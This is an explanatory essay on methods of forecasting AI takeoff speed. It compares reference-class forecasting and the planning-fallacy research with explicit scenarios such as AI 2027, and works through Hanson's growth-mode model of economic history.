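# Reference-class analogies and explicit scenarios in forecasting AI takeoff

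## What takeoff forecasts try to predict, and two ways of making them

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability in AI research to far beyond it. The term can also mean the speed of that change. The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better ones. No one has observed a takeoff, so forecasters either compare it with past events, such as the Industrial Revolution, or write out step by step how it might unfold.

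Takeoff forecasts range from weeks to decades, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they use "takeoff" to mean different things.

### Four questions under one name

When takeoff starts is a separate question from how fast AI progresses afterwards. A forecast of when a given AI capability will arrive is called a timeline, and it doesn't cover the speed of later progress. The AI Futures Project published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025, with a supplement on each question. The *Timelines Forecast* covers when the leading company will have an AI that outperforms its best programmers, and the *Takeoff Forecast* covers how long it will take to get from there to superintelligence.

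Takeoff speed needs its own forecast, because the gap between two median dates can differ from the median gap. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, gave his medians in AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview recorded some months before its August release. He put an automated coder, meaning an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, at about 2032, and an AI at least as good as top experts at nearly every cognitive task at about 2035, but his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. Either step could take far longer than its median, and these slow outcomes push the later median date out by more than the typical gap. The start date and speed of takeoff may also depend on each other. In the model that AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes, an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027,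 doubts this because the first capable system after a late start would have vast amounts of computing power already in place to use.

The speed of a takeoff depends on which milestones mark its start and end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligent AI and called takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. This summary of his view comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND with text drafted by language models and checked by staff. Newer forecasts use narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, across virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster who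 measures from automated coding will report a longer takeoff than one who measures from fully automated research, even if both expect the same events.

Continuity is distinct from speed. Progress is continuous if AI passes through the intermediate levels, with visible effects at each, and discontinuous if it skips them. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known economic version of this distinction, which calls takeoff "slow" if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first completes a doubling in one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than normal economic growth. Sarma and colleagues report that he expects a slow takeoff because AI will accelerate AI research slightly, then modestly, before it accelerates it greatly. This argument doesn't establish how long each stage would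 last. In the same review, they note that even AI 2027 may be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems improving AI, each improvement speeding the next. A little arithmetic shows what the last clause requires. Suppose AI's speed-up of research doubles in a time $T$, and each later doubling takes $b$ times as long as the one before. After $n$ doublings the elapsed time is

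$$T\,\frac{1-b^n}{1-b}.$$

If $b$ is below 1, the total time never exceeds $T/(1-b)$, however many doublings there are. In the takeoff model behind AI 2027, $b$ was about 0.7, so if the first doubling took six months, all the later ones together would take less than fourteen more. In practice, some limit on intelligence would end the series. If $b$ is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the total time has no upper limit. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's later model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if better judgement about which experiments to run is the only source of improvement.

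The curve with $b$ at 0.7 has no jumps, so an explosion can be continuous. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way, unless the observer makes strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. In the paper's example, growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after fits both curves that explode and curves that level off. The paper also points out that AI could push research to dangerous speeds without an explosion, through a merely linear speed-up.

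Another question is whether one project accelerates or the whole economy does. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson listed conditions that let the best competitor pull away from the rest, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and conditions that keep competitors close together, such as information leaks and shared standards. Yudkowsky thought "Local vs. Global Takeoff" was the right name for the topic. The distinction matters for reading forecasts because Bostrom defines takeoff by what AI systems can do, while Christiano defines it by world output. A laboratory could have a superintelligent system while economic growth barely changed, in which case the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition but would not have begun by Christiano's.

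### One question, answered twice

Take a single question with fixed endpoints: how long from automated coding to superintelligence?

A forecaster who works from history looks for earlier transitions that resemble this one. Hanson's 2008 argument started from the claims that tools often help improve other tools, that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The team he knew of that came closest to planning such a burst was Douglas Engelbart's, which built computer tools partly to build better ones. It showed the public the mouse and hypertext in 1968, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and dispersed. To estimate how long a transition might take, a forecaster might look at electricity. According to research that Sarma and colleagues cite, productivity gains across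 American manufacturing came two to four decades after manufacturers first adopted it.

Such an answer is useful because it draws on things that really happened, including delays and failures that nobody would have thought to put in a plan. But it leaves out whatever is new about the case, above all software that can work on its own successor and run in many copies. The historical record also contains no automated coder, so the forecaster has to pick a substitute, which may bear on a related but different question. The electricity figure, for example, measures how long factories took to profit from a technology that already worked, which is little help in estimating how fast a technology improves.

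The other forecaster writes a scenario with dates. In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all its coding in early 2027, and superintelligence follows about a year later. In the entry for November 2027, quoted in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, 400,000 copies of one model work together through a shared memory. This level of detail lets a reader identify the step that seems wrong, which is much harder with an average over past revolutions.

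A story like this leaves out the other ways things could go and how likely they are. Lifland says he and his coauthors wanted the account to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, but knew that many particulars were individually unlikely. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals that the story assigns to its AIs. His own forecast for the same interval has a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten, so the scenario's one-year takeoff is a single path from a wide distribution that the story doesn't show.

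### The methods in between

Most actual forecasts sit somewhere between a count of past cases and a story, and the vocabulary for them is looser than it looks.

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to one another and to a new case that their outcomes can serve as a probability distribution for it. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class. Deciding how similar the cases must be is hard. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, argues that many questions about catastrophic risk from AI have no clear reference class, since there are no past arrivals of transformative AI from which to count how often humanity came through safely. An analogy needs only one or a few past cases, and the resemblance can be looser. Writers often call analogies reference classes. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Forecasting*, for example, uses language models, nuclear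 technology and the gene-editing method CRISPR to estimate that AI might go from safe to dangerous capabilities in two to five years. Three cases from unrelated fields do not make a distribution, so this estimate is a range based on three analogies.

Trend extrapolation extends a measured curve. The most popular curve at present comes from the research organisation METR, which tracks the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Extrapolating it is a natural way to forecast timelines, but it leaves a gap when forecasting takeoff. People were doing most of the research while METR measured the trend, and takeoff forecasts try to predict how the pace will change when they no longer are.

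A causal model tries to derive the pace of takeoff from its causes. The *Takeoff Forecast* estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, then divided that time by how much AI speeds them up. In Lifland's example, which used numbers he recalled only roughly, work that would take humans three years goes five times as fast with AI, so it takes three-fifths of a year. The model held the supply of chips fixed.

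The AI Futures Project's later model lets the supply grow. With settings chosen by Lifland, one of its builders, it gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. He then raised these to 30% and 60% on his own judgement, partly because the model ignores automation in chip-making and the wider economy. Such a model is also less reliable than its precise figures suggest. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing one of the model's 33 parameters can move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

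An explicit scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future, specific enough for others to check its steps. Scenario planning, which Convergence Analysis recommends, instead tests a strategy against several futures, none of which has to be presented as likely.

These methods overlap. The AI Futures Model starts from METR's trend and adds causal feedback. Its estimate of how fast AI's research judgement improves is based on how quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures, so the causal model contains a small reference class. Conversely, Hanson counted three historical bursts, but he needed a causal story about tools improving tools before he could say what he was counting. It is therefore useful to ask which of a forecast's numbers came from past cases, which from a mechanism and which from somebody's judgement.

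### Why the choice of method matters

The choice of method matters because the two methods disagree. Some people expect that once AI can do most AI research, years of progress will happen in months or weeks. At the other extreme, Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" view, on which a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligent AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* shows where the two methods diverge. Sceptics think AI progress is limited chiefly by computing power, and automation by constraints such as the time it takes to build a factory. Under both limits, AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the result to get a little smarter again, so takeoff lasts for decades. AI 2027 argues that smarter researchers get more out of the chips they already have, and that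 about half of the scaling of AI since 2020 has come from better algorithms. Historical comparisons tend to include factories by default because the Industrial Revolution depended on them, while scenarios set inside one company tend to omit them by default.

The absence of any past intelligence explosion is weak evidence about how fast one would be, though some critics consider it conclusive. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the intelligence explosion an elegant theoretical possibility that sixty years of effort have never produced. That is a fair point against anyone who promised one by now, but the process is supposed to begin only when AI can do the work of AI researchers, and for nearly all of those sixty years it could not. AI systems now help with that work, though how much they speed it up is disputed.

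Governments have to act before the dispute over takeoff speed is settled. If takeoff lasts for decades, they can watch jobs and productivity and adjust as they go. If it lasts for months, yearly assessments arrive too late, and Sarma and colleagues warn that observing first and updating afterwards may not be realistic. Lifland finds slower takeoffs plausible but less pressing, because people can still respond to them later. This is a reason to prepare for a fast takeoff but not evidence that one is likely, and the two are easy to confuse when a vivid scenario prompted the preparation.

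### A short history of the dispute

Hanson and Yudkowsky were already debating the two methods in 2008. Hanson published a post called "Outside View of the Singularity" in June, and Yudkowsky wrote "The Weak Inside View" early in the debate that followed in November. An outside view forecasts from the statistics of similar cases and an inside view from the details of the case at hand, though later writers use both terms much more loosely. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in 2011, and in 2013 Yudkowsky set out his side at length in the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which the collected debate includes.

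Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" in 2018. Much of the argument then became quantitative. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated when AI would arrive by using the human brain as a yardstick for computing power, and in 2023 Tom Davidson modelled how partly automated research would feed back into further progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* made the case for a fast takeoff to a wide audience in 2024. AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, and in the same month Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which draws on the slow spread of earlier technologies. That December, the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind AI 2027, and its median forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. By August 2026 it had published another scenario, AI 2040.

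## When past cases count as a reference class

The outside view began as a way to correct bad planning. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Someone taking the outside view, as they defined it, looks at "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects" instead of trying to work out how a particular project will go.

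*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw the difference in a project of his own. His team was writing a course for Israeli high schools, and each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take. The estimates ran from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the course. The expert had known about the other teams when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate, but he didn't connect them with his project until someone asked.

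### Reference class forecasting in practice

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, describes a three-step procedure. The forecaster first picks a class of past projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough that they are comparable to the new project. The forecaster then uses data on how those projects turned out to make a probability distribution, and finally places the new project in that distribution.

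Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi, working for the UK Department for Transport, used a reference class of 172 completed road projects. Of these, 40% had overrun their budgets by at most 10%, and 80% by at most 32%. A planner who will accept a one-in-five risk of overspending therefore adds 32% to the estimate, so a £100 million road gets a budget of £132 million. For rail, with a class of 46 projects, a planner accepting the same risk adds 57%.

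In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup used the rail figures to estimate the cost of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, without having to guess what in particular would go wrong. The line's promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Multiplying the base cost by 1.57 gave £400 million. A budget with only a 50% chance of being enough was still £357 million.

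Much of the method's authority comes from checking that past cases are comparable before calculating anything from them. Statistical tests and other checks showed that projects within each category had a similar risk of overrun, which justified pooling them. Flyvbjerg had no distribution of overruns for information technology, the category closest to AI, and could give only a range of 10% to 200%. He thinks the method helps most with projects that are new to their planners but use well-known technology, such as a city's first metro. He also concedes that it may miss outcomes without precedent, and that a class is harder to choose when the technology is unfamiliar. Both problems apply to AI takeoff, which would be new to everyone.

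### What the experiments covered

People commit the planning fallacy when they believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. Those who finished had predicted 34 days on average and took about 55. Only 30% of the students met their best estimate, and fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could. In another study, students spoke their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish a coursework assignment. About three-quarters of those thoughts were about how the work would go, and only 7% were about past experience.

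Later studies by the same psychologists suggest that planning in more detail can make the error worse. Yudkowsky reports in *Planning Fallacy* (Read the Sequences) that people who described where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which was also when they said they usually finished, so their past record alone would have given the right answer.

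The 1994 paper tests the remedy directly, with more mixed results. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. One group first recalled how similar assignments had gone, which had no significant effect on their predictions. Another group also described a plausible way they might finish the tutorial at their usual time. This group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, while a control group predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The exercise removed the bias but did not make individual predictions more accurate. They still missed by 1.9 days on average, against 1.8 in the control group, because some students were now too pessimistic.

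A forecast based only on these students' past habits would have been even less accurate. They said they typically finished 1.3 days before a deadline, but they finished the tutorial nearly four days before. The forecast would have been about two and a half days too late on average, roughly twice the control group's error and in the other direction. One possible reason is that an hour-long tutorial differed from the assignments they had in mind. In the last of the 1994 studies, observers who predicted when someone else would finish relied more on the past and overestimated how long it would take.

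Real projects don't always run late. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes one set of projects with little or no planning fallacy in either cost or duration. The experiments support using the past to correct a known bias in people's plans for their own work. A company that announces when it will automate its own research might well have that bias, but the experiments don't show that an outsider forecasting the same event will also predict too early a date.

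Evidence from political forecasting is broader. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reviewed a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group assigned probabilities to hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Most questions concerned geopolitical events more than a month but less than a year away. The organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, so the tournament provides little evidence about forecasting very unlikely events.

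The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It gave a randomly chosen group of its volunteers about an hour of training, which covered comparison classes (another name for reference classes), averaging, statistical models and common biases. The training improved accuracy in all four years. Since the volunteers were taught all of these topics together, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from comparison classes.

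The evidence for comparison classes in particular comes from the trained forecasters' reports of which principles they had used. Comparison classes were the only principle whose reported use had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. That is encouraging, but better forecasters may have preferred the technique, or forecasters may have used it more often on questions with many precedents, which could also have been easier.

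Tetlock advised starting from the outside view and then adjusting it using the details. Kokotajlo recommended using the outside view far more than comes naturally, partly because people who did well on some questions tended to do well on quite different ones. But he noted that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so at five, ten or twenty. The forecasting tournament therefore offers no direct evidence on long-range questions about AI.

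### How similar the cases have to be

A student's past homework assignments are a good reference class for the next one because it usually resembles them about as closely as they resemble each other. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) argued that a forecast should rely on past cases alone only when there are many of them, the new case differs from them no more than they differ from one another, and similar forces are at work in each. He compared such a forecast to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls. If the new case differs from the past ones more than they differ from each other, the comparison is an analogy.

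Yudkowsky objected to using a reference class to close a discussion. A forecaster can reasonably ignore the claim that this time will be different for the student, because the record covers both when the student finished and how unreliable such claims were. He saw no comparable record for forecasts of self-improving AI, and he thought the growth modes Hanson used as precedents, such as farming and industry, were too different from it. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the argument. He thought that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that a forecaster should ask how well grounded an argument's concepts are. He wanted to see the track record of people who had reasoned with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

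The condition is also a matter of degree. Even someone who predicts this year's Christmas shopping from last year's has to judge that nothing important has changed. And forecasters have to decide which features matter before they can say how different two cases are.

Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the reference class problem. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn pointed out that any event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, and that an outcome's frequency can differ between them. In his example, a stay in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with consumption. An Englishman with consumption belongs to both classes, so two true statistics support opposite decisions about whether he should go.

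The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This would settle Venn's case if somebody had counted consumptive English visitors to Madeira, but a narrower class contains fewer cases, and soon there are too few to rely on. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that all the main interpretations of probability face some form of the reference-class problem, not just those that define probability as frequency. He concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional, meaning that they hold relative to a description of the case.

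Even in Flyvbjerg's categories, which contain many past projects, it can be unclear which class a new project belongs to. An underground metro line counts as rail, but much of it is also tunnel, and Flyvbjerg groups tunnels with bridges in a class of 34 projects. To have an even chance of staying within budget, a planner would add 40% using the rail class or 23% using the tunnel class. For an 80% chance, the planner would add 57% or 55%. A cautious planner can therefore use either class, but one who needs the most likely cost has to choose between them. The classes people propose for AI takeoff lead to forecasts that differ much more, and Yudkowsky calls the resulting exchanges "reference class tennis".

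With enough data, a forecaster doesn't have to choose a single reference class. *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017) treats the outside view as ordinary induction, much like a regression that predicts a project's duration from its budget, staff, incentives and the planners' own estimate. The data from past projects determine how much weight each feature gets. But this method needs many more cases than features. With three cases, a regression with a constant and two features will usually fit the data perfectly, even if the features are unrelated to the outcome.

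### How much a handful of cases can show

The number of cases matters even when they are all perfectly comparable. Suppose that a forecaster has $n$ past outcomes and that the next one is exchangeable with them, which means that every ordering of the $n+1$ outcomes is equally probable. This is a mathematical version of drawing from the same barrel. Suppose also that the outcomes come from a continuous distribution, so that there are no ties. If someone ranks all $n+1$ outcomes from smallest to largest, the new one is equally likely to take any rank. It falls outside the range of the old ones only if it comes first or last, and so

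$$P(\text{next outcome falls outside the past range})=\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

The formula makes no other assumption about the shape of the distribution. Applied to some of the classes above, it gives:

| Past cases | Class | Chance that the next case falls outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Any three precedents | 50% |
| 34 | Bridges and tunnels | 5.7% |
| 46 | Rail projects | 4.3% |
| 157 | Homework predictions in Yudkowsky's imaginary example | 1.3% |
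| 172 | Road projects | 1.2% |

At least nine past cases are needed for an 80% chance that the next one will fall within their range, and at least 39 for a 95% chance. With three cases, the next outcome has a 25% chance of being higher than all three and a 25% chance of being lower than all three. The formula also gives no limit on how far outside the range the next outcome might fall.

Takeoff forecasts often rest on about three precedents, as does CeSIA's estimate of two to five years until dangerous capabilities. If that range runs from the shortest to the longest of its three cases, it has an even chance of containing the true figure, but only if AI is exchangeable with all three, which is a generous assumption.

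Real comparisons usually don't meet that assumption. If a writer chooses three precedents because they all point the same way, they aren't a random sample, and their range will be narrower than a random sample's. The same applies to patterns across a few historical transitions. *The Outside View isn't magic* argues that coincidence becomes a serious explanation when a long-run trend rests on very few, selected points, and that it is even more likely when each event already has an adequate explanation of its own. A reader disputed this in the comments, suggesting that changes in how innovations spread might link several of the transitions. If there is such a shared cause, three cases can be more informative than the formula suggests, but the forecast then also requires evidence for that cause.

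### How "outside view" came to mean too much

By 2021 Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the term "outside view", which he had recommended two years earlier. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, lists practices that people called the outside view, as he remembered them from hundreds of conversations about AI and related subjects. They include reference class forecasting, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, distrusting claims that sound like science fiction, and using a prior probability that came from intuition alone. Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI would arrive is on both this list and his list of things people called the inside view.

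Kokotajlo thought all of these tools had their uses. He objected that calling them the "outside view" gave them undue credit for the experimental evidence behind reference class forecasting. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class at all. One of his examples is a forecaster who thinks that people who worry about AI are biased towards early dates, and so moves an estimate later "in accordance with the outside view". Nothing in the data determines how far to move it, whereas in the original research the size of the correction came from the past cases. The forecaster has also ignored any biases that point the other way.

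The meanings are easy to confuse, as his own earlier review shows. Simple trend extrapolation had beaten human experts in a forecasting study by Tetlock, and the review counted this as strong evidence for the outside view. The 2021 essay lists trend extrapolation as a separate method that should go by its own name.

Kokotajlo's essay opens with a claim he had heard from an unnamed person: nobody has ever seen a takeoff, so any attempt to understand one must use outside-view considerations. He replied that this is "exactly backwards". If there had been many takeoffs, their statistics would be an excellent guide to the next one, but the method is weak here because there have been none. The small-sample arithmetic supports him, since with no past cases there is no range for the next one to fall inside. But his reply doesn't make detailed forecasts trustworthy. Nobody has been able to check a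 causal model against a real takeoff either, and the planning experiments show how convincing a detailed account can be to the person who constructed it.

Kokotajlo wanted people to permanently stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and instead name the method they meant. A reviewer of the essay objected that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy" but don't give them up. In this community, tabooing a word meant setting it aside temporarily to recall what the concept was for. The reviewer had often made better predictions by remembering to take an outside view in the broad sense, and suggested only that speakers pause to say which method they mean. Kokotajlo called this suggestion very sensible but stood by his own proposal because he doubted that people shared an understanding of the term.

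Another reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's historical argument an "outside view" overstated its strength, but kept using the terms. The reviewer used "outside view" for reasoning from patterns in past events and "inside view" for reasoning from specific claims about the mechanisms involved. The distinction helps in following an argument, but the reviewer added that it doesn't make either kind of reasoning more scientific. A twenty-year trend and a hunch that something sounds too strange are both based on patterns, but they deserve very different amounts of trust.

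Yudkowsky doubted that changing the vocabulary would help. He predicted that people would start calling whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting". They would pick a few historical events that all had the outcome they wanted, declare AI another member of the class, and dismiss objections as inside-view thinking. Kokotajlo accepted that much so-called reference class forecasting was really analogy and added analogy to his list of methods. He still preferred the narrower term "reference class forecasting" because it prompts listeners to ask which class the speaker means and why that class is the best one.

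## Takeoff predicted from the history of economic growth

Robin Hanson made the best-known attempt to treat takeoff as one of a class of past events, in his case the few times when the whole world economy moved to a much faster rate of growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant rate, and estimates how fast the next one would be. Hanson revised the paper several times, and his preferred estimate in the May 2000 version is that the economy would double about every two weeks.

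### Two million years of output

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so the early figures are estimated from population. Until a few centuries ago most people lived near subsistence, and extra output mostly went into supporting more people. The economic historian Brad De Long used this relationship to turn population estimates into output estimates. Hanson used De Long's series but replaced the figures for dates before 10,000 BC, which came from a single forty-year-old source. He drew instead on newer research, based largely on genetics, that put the population at about 10,000 in two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The full series has 54 data points.

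Hanson then fitted exponential curves to the series, each with its own size and doubling time. In the model he preferred, he combined the output $x$ of an old mode with the output $y$ of a new one as

$$(x^a+y^a)^{1/a}.$$

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, form. If $a$ is 1, the form is a simple sum. A larger $a$ makes the switch between modes more sudden. In the best fit, $a$ was 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson found this difference plausible because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

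Three growth modes, hunting, farming and industry, were enough to fit the data. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier comparison, because an economy like ours could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. The largest brains have doubled in size about every 34 million years since animals became common in the fossil record.

| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
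|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | | |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | $2^{7.3}$ | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | $2^{7.9}$ | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | $2^{7.2}$ | 2.3 weeks |

The last column depends on the assumption that the next speed-up will resemble one of the earlier ones. The calculation is a single division. An industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, and $2^{7.2}$ is about 147, so a speed-up like the industrial one gives

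$$\frac{329\text{ weeks}}{147}\approx 2.2\text{ weeks}.$$

Hanson's own figure is 2.3 because he worked with unrounded numbers. He described the three results together as "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

He also worked out an example of such a transition, in which the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6% of its previous value. A year earlier the effect would have been under 0.4%, too small to notice. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040, unless it hit some limit first.

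### How much depends on the curve

Hanson also fitted a plain sum of exponentials, in which old and new modes grow side by side without affecting each other. This needed four terms. One of them doubled every 58 years from about 1730, and another doubled every 15 years and became the largest in 1903. In effect, the sum splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller steps, with speed-ups of $2^{3.9}$ and $2^{1.9}$. Dividing 15 years by each of the four past speed-ups gives:

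| Past speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|
| $2^{8.1}$ (farming) | 0.05 years, or about three weeks |
| $2^{7.2}$ (hunting) | 0.1 years |
| $2^{3.9}$ (the 58-year mode) | 1 year |
| $2^{1.9}$ (industry) | 4 years |

The slowest of these is more than seventy times the fastest, whereas in the CES model the slowest is less than twice the fastest. Both curves have eight adjustable numbers and fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES model. Data on past output are therefore almost no help in choosing between a two-week doubling time and a four-year one.

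Hanson preferred the CES model partly because he could find no historical meaning for the 58-year mode, which seemed to serve only to make the transition gradual. That is a fair reason, but the CES model's 6.3-year doubling time is also odd, because it corresponds to growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Hanson explained this by saying that the world was still in the middle of a long, slow transition.

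His formula allows a check on that explanation. In 2020, when the old and new modes are equal in size, total growth should be the average of their two rates, which implies a doubling time of about twelve and a half years, so growth should have been speeding up around the turn of the century. But according to *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses De Long's later estimates, the doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that was taking longer still.

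Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. Output grew 37-fold over the twentieth century. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, while the CES model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the industrial mode's takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. The CES model's estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed, so Hanson concluded that the method was better at estimating growth rates than dates. However, the Industrial Revolution was well under way by 1900. A harder test would be to fit the models only to data from before 1700 and see whether the method could have predicted industrial growth at all.

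Hanson's predicted doubling time also changed as he fitted different curves. In June 1998, three months before the first version of the paper, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave a doubling time of between one month and four years. By May 2000 he was using the CES model, which gave two weeks, and he thought the world economy would "likely" see the change within a century. The abstract of the December 2000 version (Hanson 2000) says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days. A later version, quoted in Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, says the economy "could see" such a change, where the May text said "will likely see". Hanson had become more cautious about whether the transition would happen, but not about how fast it would be.

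He gave a simpler version for general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. He argued that the economy doubled about every 15 years and that past transitions had sped growth up between 60 and 250 times, so with another such speedup it would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But speeding up a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives a range of about three weeks to three months. To get a week, he would have to start from something like the 6.3-year doubling time in the CES model.

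### Dates that had already passed

Hanson estimated the date of the next transition in a similar way. He assumed that each mode lasts until output has doubled about as many times as it did under some earlier mode. In the CES model, hunting had produced 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6, while industry had already produced more than 9.2. The next transition should therefore have come in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson published any version of the paper and before industry took over, which happens in 2020 in the same model. The sum of exponentials gave dates of 1963, 2032 and 2066. If the industrial mode instead lasts about 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the CES model gives 2072 and the sum gives 2162.

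Hanson reported the missed dates and then counted how many times each mode's own term doubled while it was the largest, instead of counting doublings of total output. Farming dominated for nearly 6,900 years, or about 7.6 doublings of 909 years. The same number of 6.3-year doublings takes 48 years, which gives a date of about 2067 when counted from 2020. The comparison with hunting gives 2075, and the one with brains gives 2120. These dates are all in the future, but Hanson had no evidence that this count was better than the first. The new count also depends on the 2020 starting point, which moved by forty years in his test.

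By 2008 he was describing the missed dates as a sign that a transition was due. *Economics Of The Singularity* counts nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, and concludes that the next transition is "already overdue", or due by about 2075 if brain growth is the better guide. In the blog post *Outside View of Singularity*, he wrote that the world was perhaps overdue for a transition and would be substantially overdue in a century.

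If transitions come at random, a long wait doesn't make the next one more likely, so it can't be overdue. Hanson's suggested reason for regularity is that a new growth mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size. That would justify counting doublings instead of years, but it doesn't explain why each threshold should be a few hundred times larger than the last. Karnofsky thinks the extrapolation is a reasonable best guess, but he sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any particular pattern.

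### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

Perhaps there were no separate modes, and growth has simply been accelerating. The classic version of this idea is about population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot pointed out that exponential growth implies that people don't affect one another's growth. If two groups each grow by 1% a year, so does their union, however large it is. In reality people copy one another's inventions and compete for resources, so the growth rate should depend on how many of them there are. They used the equation

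$$\frac{\dot y}{y}=s\,y^B,$$

where $y$ is population, the left-hand side is its growth rate, and $s$ and $B$ are constants. If $B$ is 0, growth is exponential. If $B$ is above 0, a larger population grows faster, and the solution is

$$y=\bigl(sB\,(t_c-t)\bigr)^{-1/B},$$

which becomes infinite at the time $t_c$. Fitting this to two thousand years of population estimates, they put $t_c$ on Friday, 13 November 2026.

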